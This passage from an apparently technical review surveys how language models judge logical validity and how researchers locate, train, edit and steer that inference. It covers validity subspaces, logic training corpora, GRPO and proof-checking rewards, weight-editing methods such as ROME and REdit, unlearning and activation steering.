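A rank-2 subspace at layer 22 was enough for inference in Qwen3-8B, as was a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 in Gemma-4-12B. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on the three test sets was 97–99% before any change, 96–99% with only the subspace kept, and about 50% (chance) with it removed. Removing the subspace hardly affected word recall, factual questions, multiplication or an ink-colour naming task, while keeping only the subspace reduced performance on these tasks to chance or below.

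#### Verdict or working

In Qwen, the subspace at layer 22 does more than control whether the model outputs "1" (for valid) or "2" (for invalid). Removing it largely spared the model's accuracy on factual questions whose answer options were also labelled 1 and 2. At the last tested layer, the subspace seems to control only the choice between those symbols. Removing it there left the model with no correct answers to the factual questions when the options were labelled 1 and 2, but did not affect its accuracy when they were labelled A and B.

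The subspaces may still hold only the verdict on an argument's validity, not the steps that led to it. They come from roughly the layers where linear probes can first read validity reliably, and in Qwen's, a straight line separates the valid arguments from the invalid ones. We would expect this if earlier layers had already worked out the answer. Removing the subspace would then make the result unavailable without affecting the calculation. Gemma's subspace may retain some of the information behind the verdict, because its activations also cluster by pattern.

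The researchers generally needed higher-rank subspaces at earlier layers, where the inference presumably happens, though their search may have missed smaller ones. In Qwen, a single number accounted for 99.98% of the variation in the activations from layer 6 onwards, and the search stalled at several layers until they treated such numbers separately.

The strongest evidence against a general core for logic comes from PrOntoQA, where the models had to deduce in one to three steps whether, for example, Hannah is a snick. Both removing the subspace and keeping only the subspace harmed performance, so it seems to contribute to these deductions but is not enough for them.

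The main experiment covers only one-step arguments from a conditional or an equivalent general rule, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. A lookup that uses only two features of the second premise would get all 10,720 items right. A subspace that preserves the model's answers could therefore be preserving the output of such a lookup rather than the result of a check for countermodels.

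### What finding the rule would require

To find the rule a model used to reach a verdict, researchers would have to identify the intermediate results that the verdict depends on, change them one at a time, and check whether the answer changes as the rule predicts. In the aneurysm example, where the scan shows no bleeding, they could look for the activation that represents whether swelling is still possible and patch in its value from a prompt that rules swelling out. If the model followed the correct rule, its verdict on "so there is no aneurysm" would change from "invalid" to "valid". If it rejected the antecedent whenever any part of the consequent was false, it would answer "valid" both times.

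Kim and colleagues come closest to this, because they describe a sequence of steps and test it by intervention. The steps explain how a small model chooses between two letters. But because they did not test invalid arguments, they cannot show that the model is following a rule of valid inference.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is broader but less detailed. It tested four models on 11 types of logical rule, giving them the truth values of simple statements and asking for the truth value of a compound one. Ablation had the largest effect in the early layers for the given facts, in the middle layers for the compound expression and in the late layers for the question. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts. The results show roughly when the network processes each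 part, but not how it combines them.

Chen and colleagues analysed only prompt pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly. When the prompts gave the facts first, 75% of the pairs met this condition for Qwen3-8B and 35% for Mistral 7B, so the results cannot explain the errors in the remaining pairs. Nguyen and colleagues identified heads that affect which rule a model applies in its written reasoning, but did not show how those heads determine that the rule fits.

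Bertolazzi and colleagues start from an error and show that a specific vector can cause it. But their vectors take effect in late layers, which may only pass on an error that arose in earlier ones.

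## Correcting inference by further training

Further training can change a model's inferences even if nobody has located their source, because it adjusts whichever weights affect the answers. For the same reason, developers can't be sure in advance whether a model will learn the rule behind their examples or only a shortcut.

### What early networks learned from logic problems

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained networks to apply rules stated in English. In a typical problem, the network reads that Bob is big, that big people are rough and that all rough people are green, and must decide whether Bob is green. A program generated the problems and their answers, marking a statement false if it could not prove it. After training, the language model RoBERTa got 99% of new problems right. A version trained on problems that needed up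 to three steps of inference scored 97.6% on problems that needed five.

Clark and colleagues also tested models on hand-written rules about electrical circuits. On the most complex set, a model trained on problems of up to five steps scored 76.7%, while one trained on problems of at most one step scored 97.5%. Almost all the errors made by the models trained on longer problems involved a kind of question that the generator had rarely produced.

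Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed that such failures need not come from a lack of capacity. Their problems contained only simple facts and rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad". They set the weights of BERT, a 12-layer network, by hand. The first layer arranged the input, and each later layer applied every rule whose conditions were already established. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps.

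They then trained ordinary BERT models on problems from two generators. The "rules first" generator chose facts and rules at random and worked out what followed from them. The "answers first" generator decided which statements would be true and chose facts and rules to fit. Either generator could produce any problem in the set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
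|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A model trained on both kinds did well on both, but its accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the problems came from a slightly different generator that produced more alternative proofs.

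Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to shortcuts that come from logic itself, not from the habits of the people who write test items. Adding a rule never makes a provable statement unprovable, so statements are more likely to be provable in problems with more rules. With the "rules first" generator, the answer was "true" for 92.7% of problems with 80 rules. A network could therefore do well by counting rules. When the researchers balanced the training problems so that the number of rules (up to 80) no longer predicted the answer, accuracy on six-step "answers first" problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

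Balancing several features at once quickly becomes expensive. If a share *p* of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", and *p* is above one half, most of the "true" ones have to go. The generator then has to produce

*k* = 1 ÷ (2(1 − *p*))

times as many problems as the balanced set will contain. For problems with 15 facts, *p* is about 0.91 and *k* about 5.5. Restricting the average length of the facts and rules as well raises *k* to 20, and fixing the number of rules at 58 raises it to about 56.

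This calculation assumes that the generator produces problems at random and discards the ones that aren't needed. A generator could instead produce matched pairs, each with one solvable problem and a copy that lacks a necessary premise. The two problems would have nearly the same counts but opposite answers. The experiment shows that a model can reach near-perfect accuracy on new problems from the training generator without having learned the rule. However, BERT is small and old by present standards, so current models might not fail in the same way.

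### A small dose of training as a diagnostic test

When a model fails a challenge test, training it briefly on similar items can help show why. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) train a model on a small number of challenge items and measure its accuracy on both the challenge test and the original one. They distinguish three outcomes.

| Challenge test | Original test | Likely explanation | Example |
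|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original level | Stays high | The original training data lacked such items | "And true is true" added to the hypothesis |
| Stays low | Stays high | The model has a limitation | Misspelled words |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two datasets conflict | Comparisons of numbers |

All three examples come from variants of MultiNLI. On the first, further training on 100 items closed more than 90% of one model's gap in accuracy between the original test and the variant. Training on 100 number comparisons closed the model's whole gap on that variant, but its accuracy on the original test fell substantially. The model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few items. More than a third of the hypotheses in the number comparisons contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral". A program with three simple rules scored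 over 80% on these comparisons.

The first outcome is weaker evidence of a repair than it seems, because a model could pass by learning to ignore the words "and true is true". The second outcome shows only that this amount and kind of training failed. The third outcome also occurred in *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), which tested inferences from tables. There, training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on altered items but lowered it on the original tests.

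A developer could apply this method to the aneurysm error by training a model on a hundred arguments that deny only one side of an "or". If the model then rejected such arguments and still accepted modus tollens, its earlier training had probably included too few arguments of this kind. If it rejected modus tollens too, the correction would have failed the locality requirement.

### Designing a corpus of logic problems

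Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, tried to design training problems that leave fewer shortcuts. They call their method Additional Logic Training, and the corpus follows four principles:

- **Arbitrary content.** The generator fills the placeholders from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, so that no subject matter predicts the answer.
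- **Insufficient premises.** Problems include near misses, such as "F" and "if F and G, then H", from which H does not follow. In preliminary experiments, models often concluded H.
- **Varied rules.** About 50 rules of inference appear in proofs of up to eight steps.
- **Varied wording.** Each logical formula has at least dozens of English versions.

The models learned to write out the proof as well as the answer. After a single pass through 100,000 problems, the average score of Llama 3.1 70B on nine reasoning benchmarks rose from 57.4% to 66.1%. Its score rose from 49.6% to 81.6% on RobustLR, which contains problems altered by small logical changes, but only from 58.9% to 66.7% on FOLIO and from 21.5% to 25.0% on the law school admission test. Averages also rose for mathematics (60.0% to 63.3%) and computer code (46.2% to 52.4%), so the training also helped with problems that don't resemble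 the corpus.

The logic results of Morishita and colleagues support only some of their four principles, although they conclude that each is indispensable. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 52.2% on the logic benchmarks after training on the full corpus, 49.9% without near misses, and 50.4% with only two rules of inference. Cutting the vocabulary to 100 words, or using one wording per formula, did not change this average, but the small vocabulary lowered the average on general knowledge and reading tasks from 61.5% to 59.4%.

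Training on invented facts can also displace real ones. The researchers used a training method that penalises moving weights far from their original values. Without it, the models did worse than they had before any logic training.

### Penalising inconsistent answers

Training can also target the relations between answers. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) start from rules that hold for any sentences. For example, if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. When their BERT model labeled a pair of sentences a contradiction, it gave an inconsistent label about 60% of the time with the two sentences swapped.

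Networks learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad their outputs are, so the researchers turned each requirement into a loss. Let *c*(P, H) be the probability the model assigns to P and H being a contradiction when P comes first. The loss for a pair of sentences is

|ln *c*(P, H) − ln *c*(H, P)|

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and equal probabilities give a loss of zero. Computing the loss doesn't require knowing whether the sentences contradict each other, so Li and colleagues could use 100,000 unlabelled pairs. They derived a second loss from requirements on three sentences. For example, if P implies H and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. With these losses, a model trained on 1% of the labelled examples was much more consistent than ordinary models trained on all the labelled examples, and training with the losses did not reduce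 accuracy.

A consistency loss can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. A model that accepts affirming the consequent in every wording already gives equivalent arguments the same verdict, so the loss doesn't penalize it. Li and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary loss on labelled examples and add the consistency losses to it.

### Practising parts of the task

A model might also learn to judge validity by practising the skills that the judgment seems to require. Rabern and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 100,000 translations into logic, 100,000 countermodels, or both. They used LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to it:

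*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a *B* with 16 columns and an *A* with 16 rows together contain about 131,000. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on English items.

| Training | Translation | Countermodels | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| Translation | 95.0 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| Countermodels | 4.3 | 23.0 | 32.0 |
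| Both | 95.7 | 22.7 | 21.3 |

Each kind of training improved the skill it targeted, but neither clearly improved validity judgments. After training on both, validity accuracy fell by 15.3 points, mostly because the model often failed to choose one of the six conclusions. It chose one in 97.3% of its responses before training, but in only 61.0% afterwards. In the rest, the trained model often copied out the options or produced long chains of steps without reaching a choice. When the model chose a conclusion, it was right 37.7% of the time before training and 35.0% afterwards. If that accuracy had stayed at 37.7%, the missing choices alone would have lowered the score to 23.0% (0.610 × 37.7%), which accounts for all but about 1.7 points of the fall.

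The experiment leaves open whether skill with countermodels helps a model judge validity, because the trained model still got more than three-quarters of the countermodels wrong, and no training example showed how to use a countermodel to choose among conclusions.

### Imitating answers and rewarding them

Supervised fine-tuning, as in Rabern and colleagues' experiment, trains a model to reproduce answers that the developers supply. Reinforcement learning instead rewards answers that the model produces itself. *ReSyn* (2026) describes this method for problems with checkable solutions, where the model produces several answers to a question and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.

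Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, compares the answers to the same question with one another. An answer with reward *r* has the advantage

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four answers is right, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

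Jiang and Zhai used both methods, each with LoRA, to train Qwen3.5-9B on their task about people in a line. Neither model's training included "in front of" or "behind". The supervised model was trained on 45,600 examples in six other vocabularies, including "left" and "right". The GRPO model was trained on 600 lines in 19 vocabularies, such as "older" and "younger", none of which concerned positions in a line. The table shows accuracy in per cent with "in front of" and "behind". For the trained models, the last column is calculated from their accuracy and how often their two answers agreed.

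| | Original wording | Reworded | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6 | 53.3 | 33 |
| Supervised | 56.4 | 55.0 | 34 |
| GRPO | 81.2 | 75.1 | 65 |

The supervised model scored 100% on the vocabularies it had trained on, but almost none of this improvement extended beyond them. GRPO also raised accuracy on twelve vocabularies not used in its training, from 61.4% to 87.6% with the original wording and from 60.2% to 83.7% with the new wording. A second run gave similar results.

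The GRPO model also practised with three times as many vocabularies, so the comparison doesn't prove that GRPO is the better method. Still, GRPO needed strikingly little training. In the main run, only 28 of the 600 training steps had any effect, because in the others the model's answers to each prompt were either all correct or all wrong.

A likely explanation is that the model already had much of the necessary information. On lines of up to 32 people, the untrained model said "yes" to 96% of the questions in the original wording, yet a linear probe could read the right answer from its activations. Jiang and Zhai divided the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" into a constant preference for "yes" and a part that depended on the right answer. GRPO reduced the preference only from 1.58 to 1.37 but raised the answer-dependent part from 0.63 to 3.60. Training therefore made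 the output depend much more on information that the network had already computed, rather than only shifting the threshold between "yes" and "no".

#### A reward for consistency that had no effect

Jiang and Zhai also gave the model a bonus when its answer agreed with its answers to other wordings of the same problem. The bonus had no effect because every answer was "yes" or "no", so each group contained at most two different rewards, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Dividing by *σ* removes the size of the difference between them, so rewards of 1.25 and 0 lead to the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

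They then compared all sixteen answers to the four wordings of a problem as one group, which allowed the bonus to have an effect. The bonus raised agreement between wordings by 1.8 points in one run and 0.2 in another, no more than the difference between runs with the same settings. When the model's answers differed, the majority answer was almost always right, so rewarding agreement added little to rewarding correct answers.

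### Rewarding valid steps

Developers can generate checkable problems in almost unlimited numbers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators of problems of adjustable difficulty, including some for logic, with automatic checks. But rewarding a correct final answer also reinforces invalid steps that happen to lead to it. In the earlier example of the patient who can go home, the faulty proof would earn the same reward as the valid one.

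Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, address this with a system called Proof-R1. They illustrate the problem with a model that infers that Alex lacks access from the fact that Alex is not a manager, which denies the antecedent. In Proof-R1, the model has to state for each step which statements it relies on, what it concludes and which rule it applies. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows from those statements, and the reward for the step depends on the result:

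| Result of the check | Reward |
|---|---|
| The step is not in the required form | 0 |
| The conclusion does not follow | 0.1 |
| The conclusion follows, but the step misapplies the stated rule or makes no progress | 0.3 |
| The step passes every check | 1 |

Later steps can build only on conclusions that the solver has accepted. In the faulty proof about the patient, the step from "no bleeding" to "no aneurysm" would therefore receive 0.1, and so would the step that relies on it. Proof-R1 also gives credit for a right answer only to the steps that lead to it, so a correct but irrelevant step gets none of that credit.

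The researchers trained four models on one collection of problems, ProverQA, and report higher accuracy on it and on two others, FOLIO and ProofWriter. The FOLIO result is the most informative about transfer, since some of its proofs need rules for "all" and "some" that the training did not include. However, the problems supply every premise in logical notation as well as in English, so the models did not have to do the translation that caused many errors in other solver-based systems.

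*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean in a similar way. For each problem, the model argues separately that a statement is true, that it is false, and that the premises don't settle it, then chooses among the three. Lean checks the proofs for "true" and "false". The text of each argument receives its own advantage in addition to the advantage for the whole response, so a valid proof can earn credit even if the final answer is wrong.

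Across six benchmarks, the average improvement over the strongest competing method was 6.39% for Qwen3-4B, 5.00% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.83% for Qwen3-8B. During testing, the system also sent rejected proofs back with Lean's error messages and allowed up to three repairs, so these figures don't measure only what the models learned. Measuring how far the training changed the models' own inferences would require testing them without Lean, both with written reasoning and with direct answering.

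### Telling a learned rule from a learned set of items

New items from the training generator are a poor test, because they contain the same shortcuts. The model that Jiang and Zhai trained on ordered lists of names got nearly every new item right. But when the names were shuffled, it scored 62.3% on the original wording and 66.1% on the new wording, on average only about four points better than before training.

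Removing a premise tests whether an answer depends on it. Clark and colleagues took problems that their model had correctly answered "true" and deleted a sentence that every proof needed. The answer should always have changed to "false", but it did so only 81% of the time. When they deleted an irrelevant sentence, the answer correctly stayed the same more than 99% of the time, so a test that included only irrelevant changes would have missed the fault.

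New words are a stronger test when the answer depends on a rule stated in the prompt. Jiang and Zhai's GRPO model was 90.5% accurate on lines of up to 32 people with the invented direction "vorpward of". Accuracy fell to 60.0% when some sentences used the converse, "morpward of", although the prompt explained how the two were related. The model's training carried over to an unfamiliar word, but the model did not reliably apply the stated rule.

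A similar limit can appear on larger problems. The GRPO model was trained on lines of 16 to 128 people. With "in front of" and "behind", its answers to the two wordings of lines with 256 or more people agreed less often than they would have by chance, given how often it answered "yes". It had become more accurate on shorter lines without learning a method that works for lines of every length.

For the aneurysm error, a developer could train a model to reject arguments that deny only half of an "or", then combine these tests to check the result. Some items would have three alternatives in the consequent, and others would use nonsense words. The most revealing items would add the premise that the scan shows no swelling, which makes the argument valid. A model that checked which possibilities the premises leave open would accept these items, but one that had only learned to reject arguments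 containing "if A then B or C" and "not B" would reject them. The developer would also need to retest ordinary modus tollens and unrelated tasks, and count unusable answers separately from wrong ones.

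## Correcting inference by editing weights or activations

Developers use model editing to try to correct one faulty inference pattern wherever it occurs without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Training on thousands of problems, by contrast, changes whichever weights affect the answers. Developers can edit the weights, sometimes using a single example, or alter the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

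### Measuring an edit

Lei and colleagues score an edit on three measures: edit success on the examples used to make the edit, generality on other instances of the same pattern, and locality, the share of the model's other correct answers that stay correct after the edit.

Suppose a model judges modus ponens, modus tollens and affirming the consequent correctly but accepts every argument that denies the antecedent. A developer has 100 arguments of each pattern and trains the model to give the correct verdict, "invalid", on one argument that denies the antecedent: "If Mary was at the wedding, Sue was at the wedding; Mary was not there; so Sue was not there". The table shows four possible results. In all four, the model still rejects arguments that affirm the consequent. The other 99 arguments that deny the antecedent test generality, and the 300 arguments of the other patterns test locality.

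| What else the edited model rejects | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the argument about Mary and Sue | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Every other argument | Yes | 100% | 33% |
| Every argument with "not" in its second premise | Yes | 100% | 67% |
| Every argument whose second premise denies the antecedent | Yes | 100% | 100% |

All instances of a pattern have the same correct verdict, so a model can score perfectly on generality simply by giving that verdict more often. The third edit removed modus tollens along with the fallacy, and a locality test would miss this unless it included modus tollens. Even the fourth edit may do damage that this test misses. Adding the premise "if Sue was there, Mary was there" makes the argument about Mary and Sue valid, but the edited model would reject this argument, which the unedited model accepted.

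### How fact editing works

Researchers developed most editing methods for facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe one of the best known, ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME treats a weight matrix *W* in one layer as a memory. A vector *k* (the key) represents a subject such as Paris, and *Wk* is what the layer adds to the activations when it meets that subject. To make the layer produce a new vector *v* instead, an editor can use

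*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*a*ᵀ ÷ (*a*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives *v*, and multiplying it by any key perpendicular to *a* gives the same result as before the edit. ROME computes *a* from statistics about keys in a large body of text, so that the edit affects other subjects as little as possible.

AlphaEdit, a later method, protects chosen facts more strictly. It restricts the change *D* to the layer's weights *W* so that *DK* = 0, where the columns of *K* are the keys of the facts to preserve. Then (*W* + *D*)*K* = *WK*, so the layer's output for those keys stays the same.

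Generality and locality have counterparts in fact editing. After an edit changes a model's answer about which country Paris is in, the model should also give the new answer when the question is reworded, and its answer for Marseille should not change. But the rewordings in Hase and colleagues' test always keep the word "Paris", so the edit can be keyed to that word. Instances of an inference pattern have no such word in common. For example, the argument about Mary and Sue has the same form as one about aneurysms and scans, but a different subject.

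### Whether knowing the location helps

It seems natural to edit a fact where the network stores it. ROME's designers chose their layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Researchers add noise to the words for the subject, which disrupts the answer, then restore the original activations at one place and see how far the answer recovers:

tracing effect = probability of the right answer with noise and restored activations − probability with noise alone

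In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.92 to 0.001. If restoring the original activation at one place in the model brings the answer back, that place evidently carries information about the fact.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J, then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

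These percentages are less informative than they look, because ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods and measures. Evidently, editing a layer can override a fact even when tracing finds little sign of the fact there.

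Later studies qualify this result without reversing it. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared editing every fact at one fixed layer with editing each fact at its own best layer. The fixed layer did nearly as well in most of their tests. On the hardest set of facts for GPT-2 XL, the success rates were 82.6% for the best fixed layer, 89.0% for the best layer for each fact, and 68.9% for the layer that causal tracing picked. Their gradient-based method, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each layer, chose layers better than tracing did. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing results and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers, but this relationship depended on the model.

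In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that edits should target the components that look up a fact, which researchers had not been searching for. Causal tracing finds components that affect the output, but these may only extract a fact that earlier layers have already looked up. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, Guo and colleagues edited the layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the sport rose quickly. These edits held up better when the question became multiple-choice and after further training meant to restore the old answers. Edits guided by output-based methods, such as causal tracing, often did no better than updating the whole network.

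Nobody knows for certain where real models store a given fact, so Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted facts about invented people in randomly chosen weights, then tried to make the models forget some of them. They scored each method on how well its weight changes identified the weights that held the facts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, though it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method given the correct locations scored 0.915, and further training brought back fewer of the addresses it had removed. For phone and licence numbers, however, the two methods were equally resistant to further training.

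These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether the model gave the new answer but not whether the old one could be recovered. The location of an edit may matter little for changing an answer and more for removing what produced the old one. Similarly, editing an inference pattern could make a model answer "invalid" in the format used for the edit while leaving the old pattern available in other formats.

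### REdit and the overlap between patterns

Lei and colleagues' method, REdit, modifies the network before the edit so that the edit will do less damage. It relies on the finding that editing one inference pattern tends to affect another if their circuits share many connections.

#### From connections to interference

Lei and colleagues first estimate which connections matter for each pattern. One of their items states that if an area has undergone uplift or powerful erosion, it has tall mountains, and that this area has none. The clean prompt asks whether erosion shaped the area. The corrupted prompt asks about the first statement in the premises instead. For each connection, they calculate

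score = −(gradient) · (corrupted activation − clean activation)

The gradient measures how the log-probability of the right answer changes with the activation. The score therefore estimates how far that log-probability would fall if researchers patched in the corrupted activation, so they don't need to run a separate experiment for every connection. They average the scores over ten items and keep the top 5% of connections as the pattern's circuit.

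They intend the corrupted prompt to require only recall. In the mountain example, however, the first statement is that the area has undergone uplift, which follows from the premises only by the same inference. The comparison could therefore miss connections that both questions need.

To measure how far apart two circuits are, Lei and colleagues compare the scores *w* and *w*′ of each connection:

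distance = 1 − Σ min(*w*, *w*′) ÷ Σ max(*w*, *w*′)

If three connections have scores of 3, 1 and 0 in one circuit and 1, 1 and 2 in the other, the distance is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. A second measure divides the sum of the differences |*w* − *w*′| by the sum of the maxima. This gives the same quantity, because the difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller. A third, different measure calculates the most efficient way to turn one circuit into the other by moving weight between connections.

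Finally, they fine-tuned the model on one pattern and recorded how much its accuracy on another pattern rose or fell. This change, called interference, was smaller for patterns whose circuits were farther apart. The correlation between distance and interference remained negative when they varied the size of the edit, the random seed and the sample of items.

#### Whether this is a law

Lei and colleagues' evidence can support a trend of interference increasing with circuit overlap, but not the proportionality they state in their "Circuit-Interference Law". They fitted a straight line with an intercept to scattered points from one model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, which answered propositional logic questions directly. Patterns with similar circuits may also tend to have the same correct answer. Training a model to give that answer more often would then affect both patterns, whatever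 their circuits had in common.

Better evidence that overlap causes damage comes from a study of unlearning rather than logic. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles. For part of the training, they let biology articles change only a small set of weights. The longer this part lasted, the more a model's final activations for biology differed from those for other subjects. They then used three methods to make each model forget biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the least separated model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the most separated models under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third.

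The data and the forgetting methods were the same for all six models, so neither can explain the difference. But the relationship was not proportional here either. Most of the models fell into two groups, and under one method a model with little separation did as well as the most separated ones. The experiment was also about knowledge rather than inference, and the models had only 254 million parameters.

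#### Reshaping the circuits before the edit

If overlap causes interference, separating the circuits first should make edits more local. For each pattern, REdit computes connection scores from two different groups of instances. It then adjusts the weights so that scores from the same pattern become more alike and scores from different patterns less alike. With one rival pattern, the loss is

loss = −ln [*e*ˢ ÷ (*e*ˢ + *e*ᵈ)]

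where *s* is the similarity within the pattern and *d* the similarity to the rival. If both are 0.9, the loss is 0.69. Lowering *d* to 0.1 reduces it to 0.37.

REdit takes five small steps on each of two comparisons, moves the model's weights towards the average of the two results, and repeats this 200 times. The averaging favours changes that help with several patterns, which should also help with patterns outside the training set. (Taken literally, the reported settings would move the weights only a millionth of the way towards the average each time, so the actual procedure presumably differs from the printed formula.)

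Two protections limit the damage from reshaping. The first penalises changes in the model's predictions on problems that it already gets right. The second concerns the direction of each update. If *g* is the direction in which the model's loss on the current items rises fastest, REdit replaces an update *u* with

*u* − ½ (*u* · *g* ÷ *g* · *g*) *g*

This halves the part of the update that would most directly affect those answers. Removing that part entirely would leave the loss on those items unchanged for very small steps. AlphaEdit's restriction *DK* = 0 applies a similar idea to stored facts.

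After reshaping, the circuits for different patterns were farther apart and interfered less with each other. Because the researchers had changed the circuits, this result supports their explanation more strongly than the original correlation did. The edit then takes ten steps of ordinary LoRA training on a single example.

#### How well the edits work

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B in per cent, at the easiest and hardest of three levels. The possible answers were "true", "false" and "neither". In the first row, generality is the unedited model's accuracy.

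| Method | Generality, level 1 | Locality, level 1 | Generality, level 3 | Locality, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.7 | – | 45.1 | – |
| LoRA | 63.8 | 84.9 | 50.1 | 92.3 |
| ROME | 67.8 | 89.8 | 51.5 | 94.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 92.2 |
| REdit | 74.1 | 94.3 | 55.0 | 94.4 |

REdit's advantage is clear at level 1. At level 3, its generality is only 0.8 points above AlphaEdit's, which is within the variation between runs, and its locality is about the same as ROME's. Even after a REdit edit, the model gets about a quarter of the other instances of the same pattern wrong at level 1, and 45% at level 3.

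The printed formula for locality is plain accuracy on the other patterns, but Lei and colleagues probably counted only the answers that were right before the edit, as their definition of locality requires. The unedited model was right only 60.7% of the time at level 1, and teaching it one pattern is unlikely to have raised its accuracy on the others to 94.3%.

On that reading, an edit can break more answers than it corrects. Level 1 has 360 items, 60 for each pattern. Raising accuracy on one pattern from 60.7% to 74.1% corrects about eight of its 60 items. The unedited model gets about 182 of the other 300 items right, and losing 5.7% of those makes about ten answers wrong. For LoRA alone, the same calculation gives two corrections and 27 losses. The balance could be better, because locality does not count wrong answers on other patterns that become right.

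Some of REdit's gain in generality may not come from the edit. Reshaping without a subsequent edit slightly raised the model's accuracy at every level. Reshaping also uses correct answers to problems from many patterns, whereas the LoRA edit uses one example. The fairest comparison would be ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems, but none of the rival methods does this. However, when Lei and colleagues reshaped the circuits of only some patterns, edits to the remaining ones still worked better than edits without reshaping, so the benefit extends beyond the problems used for reshaping.

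ROME also failed more often than the other methods on the edited examples themselves. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the fact that ROME edits only middle layers, while many components across the network contribute to inference. Another reason may be that an inference pattern has no fixed key.

They repeated the comparison with Gemma 3 1B. At level 1, REdit raised generality from 47.1% to 70.8%, compared with 64.8% for LoRA, but REdit's locality was only 80.6%. REdit also had the highest generality on questions about dates (57.6%, up from 41.5% without an edit). These tests show that the editing method works on a second model and another subject, but they did not include a check of the claimed law in either case.

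### Steering towards validity

Steering suits a bias such as the content effect, which affects many inference patterns at once.

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, ran eight models on 2,400 syllogisms. They subtracted the average activation when a model was wrong from the average when it was right, then added a multiple of the result:

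steered activation = original activation + *α* × vector

They did this at the last word position, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The table gives results for direct answers without solved examples in the prompt, at the best *α* they found between −3 and 3. The last row uses conditional steering, which chooses the sign of *α* separately for each argument.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Content effect before | Content effect after |
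|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 | 73.6 | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 | 83.3 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9 | 89.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, conditional | 77.8 | 92.6 | 17.5 | 4.0 |

Their content effect is in percentage points and, like the SemEval measure, also counts differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A model biased toward answering "valid" or "invalid" can therefore have a large content effect even if believability makes no difference. Negative values of *α* generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive values improved it on invalid ones, so part of the benefit may come from correcting this bias rather than from removing the influence of believability.

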